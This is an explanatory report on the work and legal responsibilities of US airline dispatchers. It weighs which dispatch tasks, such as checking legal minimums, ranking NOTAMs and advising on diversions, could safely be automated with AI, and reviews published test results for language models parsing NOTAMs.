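# AI assistance for airline dispatchers: which tasks first, and how reliable before staffing changes

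## What a dispatcher does and is responsible for

An airline dispatcher plans flights from the ground, authorises each one together with its captain, and follows it until it lands. Under the main US federal airline rules, a scheduled flight may not start until a dispatcher has specifically authorised it, and the dispatcher and captain share responsibility for that decision. Many other countries call dispatchers flight operations officers and often give them less authority.

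The dispatcher's role developed alongside two-way radio. *History of Aircraft Dispatchers in the United States* (Laster, 2023) traces aviation's use of the word "dispatcher", which came from the railways, to 1929 advertisements for radio equipment that let someone at the airport talk to pilots in flight. In December 1934 an American Airlines dispatcher cleared a flight to turn back towards Albany, and neither the dispatcher nor the crew knew that a blizzard had moved into its path. Federal investigators blamed the airline for not having a competent dispatcher on duty. Five months later a TWA aircraft, low on fuel and unable to land at Kansas City, crashed in Missouri and killed five people, including Senator Bronson Cutting. TWA's president resolved that no pilot would again take off without knowing what to do if the destination became unusable. These accidents led the Bureau of Air Commerce,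 then the regulator, to create the dispatcher certificate in 1937.

### One flight through a shift

*The other half of the flight deck*, by the Airline Dispatchers Federation, a professional body, describes a sample ten-hour day. A desk is one dispatcher's working position and the flights assigned to it. In the sample day, one desk handles about 38 flights, and as many as 20 may be active at once. One flight, from San Diego to Dallas/Fort Worth, runs into enough problems to show every step of the work.

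| Step | Information that comes in | What goes out |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Handover from the last dispatcher, weather, NOTAMs, aircraft defects, expected load | The limits that the plan must respect |
| Planning | Those limits, winds, temperatures, aircraft performance | Route, altitude, flight time, fuel and alternates; a shorter flight plan for air traffic control |
| Release | The finished plan and the captain's judgement of it | A signed dispatch release |
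| Flight following | Aircraft progress, new weather, pilots' reports, traffic restrictions | Messages to the captain |
| Amending or diverting | The changed conditions and the fuel left on board | A recorded amendment, or a new destination |

The dispatcher signs in at 05:00, reads the overnight log and takes over every flight in the area from the night dispatcher. Section 121.465 of the federal aviation rules, reproduced in LegalFix's *Aircraft dispatcher duty time limitations*, requires the airline to begin the duty period early enough for the dispatcher to become thoroughly familiar with the weather along a route before dispatching any aircraft. Section 121.599, in *Dispatching and Flight Release Rules* on eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations, forbids a dispatcher to release a flight without that familiarity. Because the rules concern what the dispatcher knows, a good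 automatic weather summary would not satisfy them unless the dispatcher had absorbed its contents.

Three kinds of information matter most at this stage. Weather reports and forecasts must come from the National Weather Service or a source approved by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. NOTAMs are official notices of closures, outages and hazards, such as a closed runway, a failed navigation beacon or newly restricted airspace. The airline's maintenance controllers report the condition of each aircraft. An FAA-approved minimum equipment list allows an aircraft to fly with particular items out of service under stated conditions. A defect can also force the aircraft to fly at a lower weight, which leaves less room for fuel and passengers and may change the choice of alternate airport.

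*Operational Control for Air Carriers*, the FAA's guidance for its inspectors, describes flight planning as choosing a cruise schedule and applying forecast wind, temperature and aircraft performance to a route to calculate the expected flight time and fuel burn. Computers usually do the arithmetic, but the guidance directs inspectors to make sure that each airline's manual requires dispatchers and crews to check the result, because a correct program still produces a wrong plan if an input is wrong.

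An alternate is an airport named in advance in case the destination becomes unusable. For a domestic flight, the dispatcher must list at least one alternate unless reports and forecasts show a cloud ceiling of at least 2,000 feet and visibility of at least 3 miles at the destination, from one hour before the expected arrival to one hour after it. If the forecasts for both the destination and the first alternate are marginal, the dispatcher must add a second. The weather at any alternate must meet minimums that the FAA has set for that airline.

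Fuel follows from the alternate. For a domestic airline flight the legal minimum is

*fuel to the destination + fuel from there to the most distant required alternate + fuel for 45 minutes at normal cruise.*

An aircraft that burns a constant 6,000 pounds of fuel an hour, a round figure for illustration, needs 15,000 pounds for a flight of two and a half hours and 4,500 for the 45-minute reserve, a total of 19,500. If the forecast requires an alternate airport 40 minutes beyond the destination, the total rises by 4,000 pounds to 23,500. Under Section 121.647, whoever computes the fuel must also consider wind, expected traffic delays, an instrument approach with a possible missed approach, and any other condition that may delay the landing. This requires judgement, because the section does not specify, for example, how many minutes of delay to expect at Dallas on a stormy day.

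Planning ends with the dispatch release, which authorises the flight, states its conditions and includes the latest available weather for the destination, any intermediate stops and the alternates. Under section 121.663, in eCFR's *Responsibility for dispatch release*, the captain and the dispatcher may sign the release only if both believe the flight can be made safely. The signatures may be electronic. The dispatcher may let someone else sign for a particular flight but may not delegate the authority to dispatch it.

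A dispatcher's duty to inform continues after signing, which can happen hours before departure. In the FAA's *Request for Legal Interpretation of 14 C.F.R. § 121.601*, the agency's lawyers concluded that a flight begins when the aircraft leaves the gate, rejecting one airline's argument that it begins when the captain signs. They also concluded that the dispatcher must keep passing on new weather and airport information before the aircraft leaves the gate, during the taxi to the runway and throughout the flight. The duty covers only information that may affect safety, so the dispatcher must also decide what to pass on.

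Once the San Diego flight is airborne, the dispatcher follows it along with the desk's other flights. The airline must be able to reach each aircraft within four minutes under normal conditions, by a system independent of air traffic control, according to the FAA's *Part 121 Air Carrier Operational Control* (2016), an advisory document for airlines and inspectors. In a typical exchange from the federation's sample day, two pilots report moderate ice at 28,000 feet over the Great Lakes at 09:00, and the dispatcher moves a Boston to Chicago flight up to 32,000 feet.

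At 11:00 a thunderstorm settles over Dallas/Fort Worth. The dispatcher arranges Austin as the alternate for the San Diego flight and works out whether the fuel covers holding, the leg to Austin and the 45-minute reserve. The release may change in flight to include any alternate within fuel range, but the new airport must pass the same tests as the old one, and whoever makes the change must record it. The record should include the reason for the change, any new limits, the weather and NOTAMs for an added airport, who authorised the change, who agreed to it, and when it takes effect. If either the dispatcher or the captain believes that the flight cannot safely reach Dallas, the captain must not continue towards it unless the captain judges that there is no safer course, in which case continuing counts as an emergency.

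From 14:00 the dispatcher updates the log with diverted flights and open defects, then goes through it with the next dispatcher. The next dispatcher takes over the desk and, with it, responsibility for every flight still in the air.

### Joint responsibility and operational control

The legal term for the power at work in all these steps is operational control: authority over starting, conducting or ending a flight. Section 121.533, as printed in the FAA's *Responsibility for operational control* (2014), divides responsibility for it between a company and two people. The airline is responsible for operational control as a whole. The captain and the dispatcher are jointly responsible for planning the flight before departure, for delaying it and for releasing it. The dispatcher also has three duties of their own:

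- monitoring the progress of each flight;
- issuing information necessary for its safety;
- cancelling or redispatching it if either the dispatcher or the captain thinks that it cannot operate safely as planned.

Section 121.535 applies the same scheme to flag operations, which are scheduled flights abroad and some serving Alaska, Hawaii and US territories.

A flight can depart only if both the captain and the dispatcher agree, so either can stop it before departure. The FAA's advisory document describes this joint responsibility as a way of minimising decision errors, because it forces the two to coordinate closely. It also protects the decision from commercial pressure. After a fatal accident in January 2000, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, recommended that the FAA instruct airlines not to suggest continuing a flight for the sake of the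 schedule. Airlines may still cancel a flight before its release because they lack aircraft or crew, without asking the dispatcher.

The balance of authority shifts toward the captain once the aircraft is moving. AirlineGeeks' *Airline Dispatchers* (2025) describes the dispatcher and captain as sharing responsibility for the operation, with the captain in full control of the aircraft. Under a 2010 FAA legal interpretation, a dispatcher who learns of an emergency must notify the captain, find out what the captain has decided and document the decision. The dispatcher may declare an emergency and act alone only when unable to communicate with the captain, and may not overrule the captain's decision.

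### The certificate and the duty day

A federal regulation and a federal statute both reserve the job for certificate holders. Section 65.51, in eCFR's *Aircraft Dispatchers*, requires anyone who shares operational control with a captain as a dispatcher to have the certificate in their personal possession. U.S. Code's *Aircraft dispatching*, section 44748(a) of Title 49, which Congress added in 2024, bars anyone without the certificate from serving as a dispatcher for an air carrier. Section 44748 also requires airlines to keep enough dispatchers on duty and, outside emergencies, to dispatch only from their own centres.

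A candidate for the dispatcher certificate must be at least 23, understand English, and pass a knowledge test and a practical test. The knowledge test mostly covers weather, navigation, aircraft performance and the rules, but also human factors, judgement and crew communication. Before the tests, the candidate must complete an approved course of at least 200 hours or have two years of relevant experience in the previous three, for example as a military pilot or an air traffic controller. eCFR's *Aircraft dispatcher qualifications* also requires certificate holders to train on the relevant group of aircraft and observe flight operations for at least five hours before they can work a desk.

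Software cannot hold this role under present US law. The FAA issues the certificate to an individual who meets age, English and testing requirements, and can suspend or revoke it if that person performs unsafely. The release also depends on what two people believe. An airline could let a program assemble the weather, compute the route and draft the release without violating section 65.51, but it could not let the program authorise the flight. Airlines already use software for much of the computing. Because the requirement is now in statute as well as in regulation, the FAA could not remove it just by rewriting its own rules.

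Section 121.465 limits dispatchers' hours because they get tired. The FAA's *Aircraft Dispatcher Duty Time*, another legal interpretation, gives the ordinary limit as 10 consecutive hours, with provisions for additional duty within a 24-hour period. Training and other work for the airline count towards the limit. The rule makes an exception for emergencies beyond the airline's control. Under the printed Code of Federal Regulations, the FAA may also authorise longer duty at stations outside the 48 contiguous states if the dispatcher gets at least eight hours off in every 24. Within the limit, a dispatcher stays on duty until each flight has landed, left their jurisdiction, or been handed over to another qualified dispatcher.

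### Charter flights and other countries

American charter airlines can fly the same types of jet as scheduled airlines under different rules. The FAA's *Prohibition of Remote Dispatching* (2026), a proposed regulation, explains that scheduled airlines must use certificated dispatchers, while charter airlines, whose flights the rules call supplemental operations, may use flight followers. Flight followers need no certificate but must have authority from the airline's director of operations, who shares responsibility for the flight with the captain. The captain of a charter flight must also obtain airport and weather information before and during the flight, whereas on a scheduled flight the dispatcher must supply it. According to the FAA's inspector guidance, these charter airlines typically employ certificated dispatchers anyway.

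Smaller commuter, charter and air ambulance operators come under different rules, Part 135. Many leave day-to-day control of flights to the pilot alone. These operators must be able to locate a missing aircraft. Large helicopter ambulance fleets must also run an operations control centre, but its staff do not need a dispatcher certificate.

According to the federation, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets aviation standards, has recognised the dispatcher's job since 1957, but the job's legal status varies widely among member states. Brazil issues a personal certificate modelled on the American one and requires it for airline operations. Canada has several tiers of operational control, and Type A mirrors the US system of joint responsibility. The European Union has no personal licence for flight operations officers. Each airline trains its own, and responsibility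 rests with the airline and the captain. The United Kingdom does not certificate individuals either, and instead approves the airline's arrangements. Australia uses schemes specific to each airline.

### Whether shared responsibility is safer

No published study appears to have compared accident rates under joint responsibility with rates where the captain and the airline are solely responsible. Such a comparison would be difficult because scheduled airlines rarely have accidents, and countries that treat dispatchers differently also differ in weather, terrain, fleets and regulators.

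The nearest evidence comes from small American operators. The NTSB's *Safety and Industry Data Improvements for Part 135 Operations* (2024) reviewed 116 fatal and 460 nonfatal accidents from 2010 to 2022. It identified 12 that involved weak operational control or flight locating, which together killed 45 people, and recommended that the FAA require certificated dispatchers at all but the smallest of these operators. The 12 cases make the recommendation plausible, but there is no control group to compare them with. The NTSB also found that neither its own records nor the FAA's flight-activity data could be used to calculate accident rates for the different segments of the industry.

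The report contains one comparison, in which the FAA found significantly better safety records among law enforcement and air ambulance operators that required the pilot and another authorised person to agree on a release than among comparable operators that did not. This supports having a second person agree to the release, though not necessarily a certificated one. Operators that choose such a system may also be more careful in other ways, which could explain some of the difference.

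Authority can also be shared in name only. Seven of the board's 12 accidents happened at operators where the pilot nominally shared authority with someone on the ground. In 2015 a sightseeing flight crashed near Ketchikan, Alaska, killing nine people. Company procedure required the flight scheduler and the pilot to agree that the flight was safe, but they never discussed the weather, and the decision fell to a pilot with less than two months of air tour experience in the region. In 2011 an air ambulance pilot in Missouri told a company communication specialist before takeoff that the helicopter did not have enough fuel to reach the hospital, and asked for help finding fuel nearby. The company had not qualified its specialists to give that guidance. The helicopter ran out of fuel, and all four people on board died.

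Laster's history supports the same conclusion from the airline side, describing accidents from the 1930s onward that led to better dispatching. Laster chose cases in which dispatch had contributed to the accident and safety improved afterwards. These cases explain why the American rules developed as they did, but they cannot be used to estimate how many accidents a certificated dispatcher prevents.

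## Which tasks could be automated first

US law keeps the release of an airline flight in human hands, but it leaves airlines free to automate much of the work that leads up to it. How safely they can do so depends on what happens when a tool makes a mistake. For any one task, the risk of relying on the tool is roughly

*the tool's error rate × the chance that nobody catches an error in time × the harm that an uncaught error does.*

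Suppose a tool makes an error on one flight in 1,000 and a check catches 99% of errors. Alaska Airlines operates roughly 1,500 flights on a typical day, according to Rose (2026), in *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*. At that volume, an error would get past the check about once every 67 days, compared with three errors every two days without the check. The error and catch rates are invented for illustration, and the calculation holds only if the check isn't prone to the same errors as the tool.

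### Five tests for a task

Five questions help to place a task in the order:

1. How much harm could an error do if it goes unnoticed? A clumsy message costs a query from the pilot, while a missed runway closure could cause an accident.
2. Can a fixed rule or a second source confirm the output quickly? A fuel total is easy to recompute. The choice between two diversion airports is not.
3. How long do the dispatcher and captain have to correct an error before it matters?
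4. How often does the task occur? A task that comes up on every flight soon shows how often a tool fails at it.
5. Do the inputs reach the airline in a form that a program can read, and does the airline record what dispatchers decided?

The questions about harm, checking and time matter most because they determine how much damage an error can do. Frequency and inputs mainly determine how soon an airline can learn the error rate. In round figures, an airline with 1,500 flights a day would see more than 10,000 cases a week of a task done on every flight. If one flight in 400 diverted, it would see about 26 diversions a week, each with different weather and fuel.

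### Types and levels of automation

Most dispatch tasks mix several kinds of work, and software can do one kind without the others. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four kinds: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. On the flight from San Diego to Dallas, a tool might fetch the new Dallas forecast, predict that the storm will still be there at arrival, choose Austin as the alternate, and send the amended release. An airline could automate only the prediction and leave the other three steps to the dispatcher.

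Each type of work can also be done at any level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. At the lowest level of the ten-level scale for decisions, the computer offers no help. At higher levels it lists the options, narrows them to a few, or recommends one. At still higher levels it acts if a person approves or, one level up, acts unless a person vetoes within a limited time. At the highest level it acts on its own and ignores the person.

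Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to look first at how automation affects its users' workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills, and then at its reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. The five tests give more weight to reliability and consequences, but the effects on users still matter because if a tool makes dispatchers less attentive, they are less likely to catch its errors.

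### A ranked list of tasks

*Global Standardization of Operational Control in the Era of AI* (2025), a paper by the International Federation of Airline Dispatchers Associations (IFALDA) for the UN aviation body's assembly, lists eleven core functions of the job, including evaluating NOTAMs, monitoring flights, applying the fuel policy and checking crew duty limits. Many of them combine different kinds of work. Applying a fuel policy, for example, means collecting a forecast burn, checking a legal minimum and judging how much extra to carry. The table therefore divides the job by kind of work, with the safest candidates for automation at the top. The order is a judgement, not an industry standard.

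| Task | Harm if an error goes unnoticed | Quick check | Time to correct | How often | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting weather, notices, defects, loads and positions | Moderate to high, since later steps use the data | Yes, against the source and its time stamp | Usually hours | Every flight | Mostly digital |
| Checking legal minimums, weight limits and crew hours | High, but usually only if conditions also turn bad | Yes, by recalculation | Usually hours | Every flight | Mostly digital, some free text |
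| Ranking NOTAMs and weather warnings, deleting none | High for a buried runway closure | Partly | Usually hours | Every flight | Digital, but heavily abbreviated |
| Flagging flights that depart from their plans | High if fuel runs low unseen | Partly, by looking at the flight | Minutes to hours | Every flight, though real trouble is uncommon | Mostly digital |
| Drafting routes, altitudes and fuel | Moderate for the route, high for fuel | Limits yes, likely delays no | Hours before departure, less after it | Every flight | Mostly digital |
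| Sending routine messages and making small replans within set limits | Low to moderate | Yes for the limits | Minutes | Many times a shift | Mostly digital, some voice |
| Advising on diversions and disrupted schedules | High | Only in part | Minutes | Uncommon, and each case differs | Patchy |
| Agreeing to release a flight | Very high | Only by the captain | Until departure | Every flight | Data digital, judgement not |
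| Using emergency authority | Very high | No | Seconds to minutes | Rare | Patchy, often voice |

Three of these tasks, one from the top, one from the middle and one from near the bottom, show how the tests work.

**Checking legal minimums.** A program could check whether the forecast requires a domestic flight to have an alternate airport. If it overlooks a forecast that the ceiling will drop to 1,800 feet, below the 2,000-foot limit, forty minutes after arrival, the flight leaves with no alternate and no fuel to reach one. In the earlier fuel example, that is a shortfall of 4,000 pounds. The error could be grave, but only if the weather prevents the flight from landing at its destination.

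The forecast check for alternate airports runs on every flight, and its inputs are mostly coded numbers. A separately written program can repeat the check almost at once, and the captain has the same forecast on the release. There are usually hours in which to add an alternate, although after takeoff the choice is limited to airports within reach of the fuel on board. The check's weak point is an outdated forecast, because two programs reading it will reach the same wrong answer. The second program must therefore compare the forecast's issue time with that of the latest one from the weather service.

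An airline could safely let such a program block a release, but not approve one. A mistaken block would take the dispatcher a few minutes to resolve, and if the program missed a problem, the flight would still get the human review it gets now, as long as the dispatcher kept doing that review. The program also checks only the legal minimum and leaves the allowance for likely delays to the dispatcher.

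**Ranking NOTAMs.** A speaker describing the system at Breeze Airways in Aircraft IT OPS (2025) estimated that perhaps 15 percent of the NOTAMs dispatchers see concern their flight, at desks that handle 20 to 30 flights a day. Assuming a round 100 notices per flight, a desk with 25 flights would receive 2,500 notices a day, of which 375 would matter. Dispatchers do this task for every flight and usually have hours to act. The notices are already digital, though written in dense abbreviations.

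Checking is harder because whether a notice matters depends on the flight plan. A closed taxiway may be trivial for one aircraft but block the only usable path for a larger one. The tool should therefore reorder notices and never delete them, so that the dispatcher or captain can still find a runway closure it ranked too low.

Ranking notices without deleting any offers less protection than it seems to, because dispatchers may read only the ones at the top. Akhtar, a working dispatcher in Qatar, points out in the preprint *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Airline Operational Control Centers* that slow manual review at least gave every flight similar scrutiny. With a ranking tool, a hazard that the tool fails to flag may go unseen, such as a closure ranked sixtieth when dispatchers stop reading at the twentieth notice. Airlines can reduce this risk with fixed rules that always list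 closures at the destination and alternate airports first, regardless of the model's ranking.

**Advising on diversions.** Fuel limits the time available to correct an error. An aircraft burning 6,000 pounds an hour that arrives over Dallas with 2,000 pounds more than it needs for the alternate and its reserve can hold for 20 minutes. If bad advice uses up 15 of them, the captain has five left. No formula can confirm the choice of airport, because it may depend on gates, fuel trucks and how many other flights are heading to the same place.

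The evidence also builds up slowly. Langer (2022), in *DiSpAtCH*, a doctoral project on tools for disrupted airline operations, reports that airlines often do not record their decisions during disruptions because they see no immediate benefit. Langer had to train the project's models on data from a simulated airline. The research concerned delays, aircraft swaps and cancellations more than diversions, but an airline has the same problem if it does not record why a dispatcher chose to divert to Austin rather than Houston.

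Part of choosing an airport can still be automated early. A program can rule out airports where the runways are too short or the weather is below minimums, and those too far away for the available fuel, since these are checks against fixed limits. It can then show how much fuel would remain on arrival at each of the others. The dispatcher and captain choose among them.

The same division of work explains why routine messages rank above diversion advice. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine language models on realistic controller-pilot exchanges. They scored about 4.1 out of 5 for handling callsigns and for brevity, but only 2.1 for operational correctness. Showing them a worked transcript made their wording more like a human controller's but did not improve their scores from automated judges. The study recommends keeping such models outside the control loop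 but letting them draft routine transmissions. It also proposes connecting them to live operational data, so their inputs may account for some of the low correctness score. In dispatch, a message that reports a new gate or a small altitude change can follow a template, with its figures taken directly from the airline's database.

Releasing a flight ranks near the bottom because it is the last chance before departure for someone on the ground to catch errors from all the earlier steps, and handing it to software would weaken that check. It does well on frequency and inputs, since every flight needs a release and most of the data behind it are digital. Emergency authority comes last because it does worst on every test. The dispatcher may act alone only after failing to reach the captain, so nobody is left to object to the decision.

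### The order airlines have followed

Airlines put route tools ahead of most other new aids, mainly because better routes save money. This preference goes back at least to the 1990s, when NASA commissioned a design for an advanced dispatcher's workstation and Wilson, Wright and Couluris began with the flight planner (*Advanced Free Flight Planner and Dispatcher's Workstation Preliminary Design Specification*, 1997). Their prototype searched a grid of forecast winds and temperatures for the best route, altitude and speed, then repeated the search on finer grids. They also gathered more than 10,000 American Airlines flight plans from four days, chosen to include a calm summer day, severe thunderstorms, a strong winter jet stream and a snowstorm.

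Alaska Airlines began using Flyways, a route tool from the company Air Space Intelligence, in 2021. Time described an early case in which the program proposed a different route for a flight from Oklahoma City to Seattle. It had predicted that a storm cell would become a thunderstorm around takeoff, and it accounted for a military closure north of Amarillo. The dispatcher conceded that the new route was safer and more efficient. Alaska estimates that it saves roughly a million gallons of fuel a year with the tool.

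In *Flight Planning in the Digital Age* (2024), the International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, names fuel, emissions and punctuality as the main drivers of more automated flight planning. The paper also discusses safety but doesn't list it as a main driver. In Aviation Week's *From Reactive to Predictive*, a product director at Flightscape, which sells flight-planning software, names fuel and labour as the two big costs.

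The order in which airlines have automated these tasks is closer to the safest order than it first appears. Computers were already collecting data and calculating fuel before the new route tools arrived. A route suggestion is also easy to reject, because the dispatcher can use the standard route instead. Dispatchers in Alaska Airlines' trial did so about two-thirds of the time, sometimes because they were not comfortable with the weather, according to Fortune (2021). A suggestion does the most harm if it leads someone to carry too little fuel, so an airline could adopt the suggested route and keep its old fuel margin until it has evidence for the new one.

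One operator appears to have skipped to the last task on the list, releasing flights. Teamsters Local 284 (2024), a union that represents dispatchers at the private jet company NetJets, said that a new automated system would release some flights before any dispatcher had reviewed them. NetJets had previously told customers that both its pilots and its certificated dispatchers approved every flight. The union filed a grievance, and its press release gives only the union's side. NetJets is not a scheduled airline, so the federal requirement for a dispatcher's agreement does not apply to it, but the pilot would be the only person checking those flights before departure.

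### What the industry wants to keep human

Dispatchers' groups accept the use of AI for many of the tasks at the top of the list. In the Airline Dispatchers Federation's *Welcome from the Chairman* (2026), Jake Zelman, who leads the federation's work on new aircraft and airspace, accepts that AI can process data, generate options and optimise, but reserves accountable judgement, regulatory responsibility, ethical decisions and human coordination for people. The federation's standing position, in *Artificial Intelligence*, is that AI should augment dispatchers' professional judgement, not replace it. IFALDA wants every safety-critical dispatch function to have a tested human override, and certified people to hold final authority. The Transport Workers Union, which represents dispatchers at 15 carriers, wants air taxis to have human dispatchers too (*AAM Advancements Must Include Existing Aircraft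 Maintenance Standards, Human Dispatchers*).

Airlines and software companies similarly describe these tools as leaving decisions to people. Bret Peyton, who runs Alaska's network operations control, told Rose that Flyways suggests routes but does not choose them, and that dispatchers needed some convincing of this. According to Alaska Airlines' *Alaska dispatchers and Silicon Valley are revolutionizing more efficient, sustainable ways*, dispatchers decide when to use the suggested routes. Flightscape's director says that people must weigh the options on disrupted days. IATA expects the filing of flight plans to become automatic and the dispatcher to become a "flight manager" with a wider role. Knight (2026), in *Will Flight Dispatchers Be Replaced by AI?*, written for the software company SkedFlex, attributes to IATA's paper a vision of automating 80 to 90 percent of routine work, but the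 paper contains no such figure.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because dispatchers' groups are defending their members' profession and companies that sell or introduce these tools need dispatchers to accept them. The reasons each side gives should be assessed on their own merits.

IFALDA warns that AI can produce plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. This is a strong objection to letting a language model summarise NOTAMs without showing the original text. It barely applies to a program that compares a forecast ceiling with 2,000 feet, which can be wrong but cannot make up information. The objection therefore supports automating checkable tasks first and does not rule out automation in general.

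IFALDA's point about novel situations applies most to diversions and emergencies. Its paper asserts that AI cannot fully match people on cases outside its training data, but does not compare the two. Even experienced dispatchers meet some emergencies only once in a career. Until someone tests both on the same unusual cases, it is safer to assume that a tool's good record on routine days does not carry over to them. Flightscape's plan to leave disrupted days to people rests on the same assumption, but dispatchers who hand over routine work may get less of the practice they most need on those days.

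Better software would not answer the argument that dispatchers are needed for accountability. The FAA can revoke a dispatcher's certificate but cannot penalize a program in a comparable way. However, a country can place the responsibility elsewhere, as the European Union does with the airline and the captain. Accountability alone therefore requires a person or company to answer for the decision, though not a certificated dispatcher to review each flight. Signing off on a flight also means little without time to consider it, and IFALDA itself reports that in some countries one person oversees hundreds of flights a day.

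IFALDA also argues that leaving operational control to the captain alone creates a single point of failure, because the captain depends on radio or data links for new information while the dispatcher has continuous access to it on the ground. This is a good case for a second party on the ground, but it does not show that the second party has to be a person. An automated monitor would depend on the same links to reach the aircraft.

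In research that Akhtar reviews, air traffic controllers preferred to keep short-term actions and were more willing to hand over long-range planning and routine work. Akhtar expects dispatchers, too, to be more willing to hand over fuel planning than the handling of a disruption in progress. The controllers' preferences match the ranking by time available to correct an error, but they show only what controllers are comfortable with, not how well controllers or machines perform.

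## Screening notices, weather and aircraft defects

Before agreeing to a release, a dispatcher reads the flight's NOTAMs, the weather reports and forecasts, and the list of faults the airline has allowed the aircraft to fly with. Most of these items don't change the plan. Software can shorten the reading, as long as someone still sees the few that matter.

### The reading before a release

NOTAMs make up most of the volume. The US Department of Transportation counts more than 4 million new ones a year, or about 11,000 a day. In *Knots*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) collected 12,347 notices from around the world, ranging from 3 to 1,541 words and averaging about 45. In a statement attached to the NTSB's *Taxiway Overflight, Air Canada Flight 759* (2018), Bruce Landsberg, then the board's vice chairman, blamed the overload on legal liability. In his view, the system protects regulators and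 airports by listing everything that might conceivably matter, and leaves pilots and dispatchers to find the few notices that do.

Most weather information arrives in code. *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports* (Darrell, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a METAR, the standard coded airport observation, for Half Moon Bay in California. It gives a westerly wind of 5 knots, visibility of 9 miles, a cloud ceiling at 6,000 feet, a temperature of 14°C and a dew point of 13°C. The ceiling and visibility are well within the legal limits, but an experienced dispatcher might also notice that the temperature is one degree above the dew point, so a little cooling could bring fog. A program can check for that too, but only if someone has written a rule for it.

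The minimum equipment list limits how long an airline may defer each repair, usually to 3, 10 or 120 days, and how the aircraft may fly in the meantime. For example, an aircraft with a failed wing anti-icing system generally may not fly into forecast icing. Because the list numbers its items, software can store the limits for each one and apply them as soon as maintenance staff open that item. The software is less reliable when staff enter a defect late or under the wrong number, or when a condition appears only in free text.

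The three kinds of information also have to be read together. In an invented example, an aircraft needs 5,600 feet of dry runway to land, a brake defect adds 10% to that, and rain adds a further 15%. The runway is 8,000 feet long, but a NOTAM closes 1,000 feet of it.

| Conditions | Runway needed | Runway available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and shortened runway | 6,440 feet | 7,000 feet | Passes |
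| Brake defect and shortened runway | 6,160 feet | 7,000 feet | Passes |
| Brake defect and rain | 7,084 feet | 8,000 feet | Passes |
| All three | 7,084 feet | 7,000 feet | Fails |

A tool that screens notices, weather and defects separately would miss this problem. The same notice is harmless for the dispatcher's next aircraft, which has working brakes.

### From a notice to a ranked list

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *NOTAM-Evolve*, work through a notice whose text is only "DEN RWY 17L/35R CLSD". Its coded header and time fields give the code for a closed runway (QMRLC), Denver's airport (KDEN) and the closure times, 02:54 to 12:00 Universal Time on January 1, 2023. From this the language model produces two records, one for runway 17L and one for 35R, each marked closed to takeoffs and landings for all types of aircraft and flight. The two names refer to opposite ends of the same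 runway, so separate records let a program find the closure whichever end a flight plan names.

The next step is to match the records to a flight. A program compares the airport code with the departure airport, destination and alternates. For a notice about airspace, it checks whether the planned route crosses the area at the affected altitudes. It then checks the time:

*start of closure − margin ≤ expected landing ≤ end of closure + margin.*

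With a one-hour margin in case the work overruns, the Denver closure would matter to a flight due at 12:30 but not to one due at 13:30. The program has to repeat the check whenever the expected landing time changes.

Finally, the program ranks the matches. A closure of the only runway long enough for the aircraft belongs at the top, and a failed light on an unused taxiway near the bottom.

Some notices leave out an important fact. One in the *NOTAM-Evolve* paper closes the whole airport at Choiseul Bay in Solomon Islands without naming a runway, so a program that searches only for runway closures would miss it. The researchers' system looks up the airport in a database of linked facts, finds its runway and marks that closed too. Another notice reports that a runway's approach lights extend only 300 metres. International standards class such a system as basic, and crews generally need better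 visibility to land with basic lights, but the notice leaves this out.

### Rules, trained classifiers and language models

A rule-based filter looks for codes and phrases listed in advance. It behaves predictably, it cannot invent a closure, and an engineer can trace every error to a particular rule. But it misses any wording that its writer did not foresee, and a closed runway can be described in many ways. The instructions that Liu and colleagues gave their model for finding closed runways list CLOSED, CLSD, NOT AVBL, UNAVAILABLE and SUSPENDED, among others.

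A classifier learns categories from notices that people have already labelled. Dangerous kinds of notice may be rare, and a classifier tends to overlook categories with few training examples. *Recognition and Processing of NATOM* (2021) describes one remedy, a system that first learns to represent the text as numbers, then learns the categories in a separate stage that gives rare ones more weight. A classifier can also score each notice, so an airline can lower the threshold for flagging one and accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses.

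A language model follows written instructions and needs few labelled examples. It handles odd wording better and can draw simple inferences, but it may fill in a field with a value that the notice does not support.

Two experiments from November 2025 compared rules, a trained extraction model called UIE, and language models. In *Knots*, two dispatchers labelled the notices independently and a third settled their disagreements. The researchers scored each system by F1, which combines precision (the share of extracted values that are correct) with recall (the share of correct values that the system finds). *NOTAM-Evolve* used 10,000 notices and a stricter measure that counted a notice as correct only if every field was right.

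| Method | F1 on runway and taxiway notices in *Knots* | Notices with every field right in *NOTAM-Evolve* |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written patterns | 36.1% | 42.5% |
| UIE | 51.5% | 35.0% |
| Best language model tested | 84.2% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 82.8% (DeepSeek-R1) |

Language models clearly did best on both tests, but their scores varied with the type of notice. In *Knots*, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 96.3% on landing aids but only 77.4% on airspace restrictions, which are longer and required the model to apply more rules at once. Adding five worked examples to the instructions raised the score of a smaller model, GPT-4.1 Nano, on flight hazards from 55.0% to 81.7%. *NOTAM-Evolve* also trained a small model on its own correct and incorrect answers, which raised its score from 45.8% to 76.2%. On runway notices it scored 83.6%, ahead of the much larger DeepSeek-R1 at 79.2%. An airline could run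 a model of that size on its own computers, without sending data to an outside company.

These figures are not miss rates, because a model that found a runway closure but gave the wrong type of flight also failed. DeepSeek-R1's 79.2% therefore does not mean that it overlooked a fifth of closures. The low scores for hand-written patterns similarly understate how well a rule could do a narrower job, such as flagging every notice with the code for a closed runway.

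AI companies have released much stronger models since these tests, which also included GPT-4o, GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek V3.2. There appears to be no published NOTAM test of the newer models, so the scores probably understate what a language model could do now, though by an unknown amount. The hardest notices may still cause trouble.

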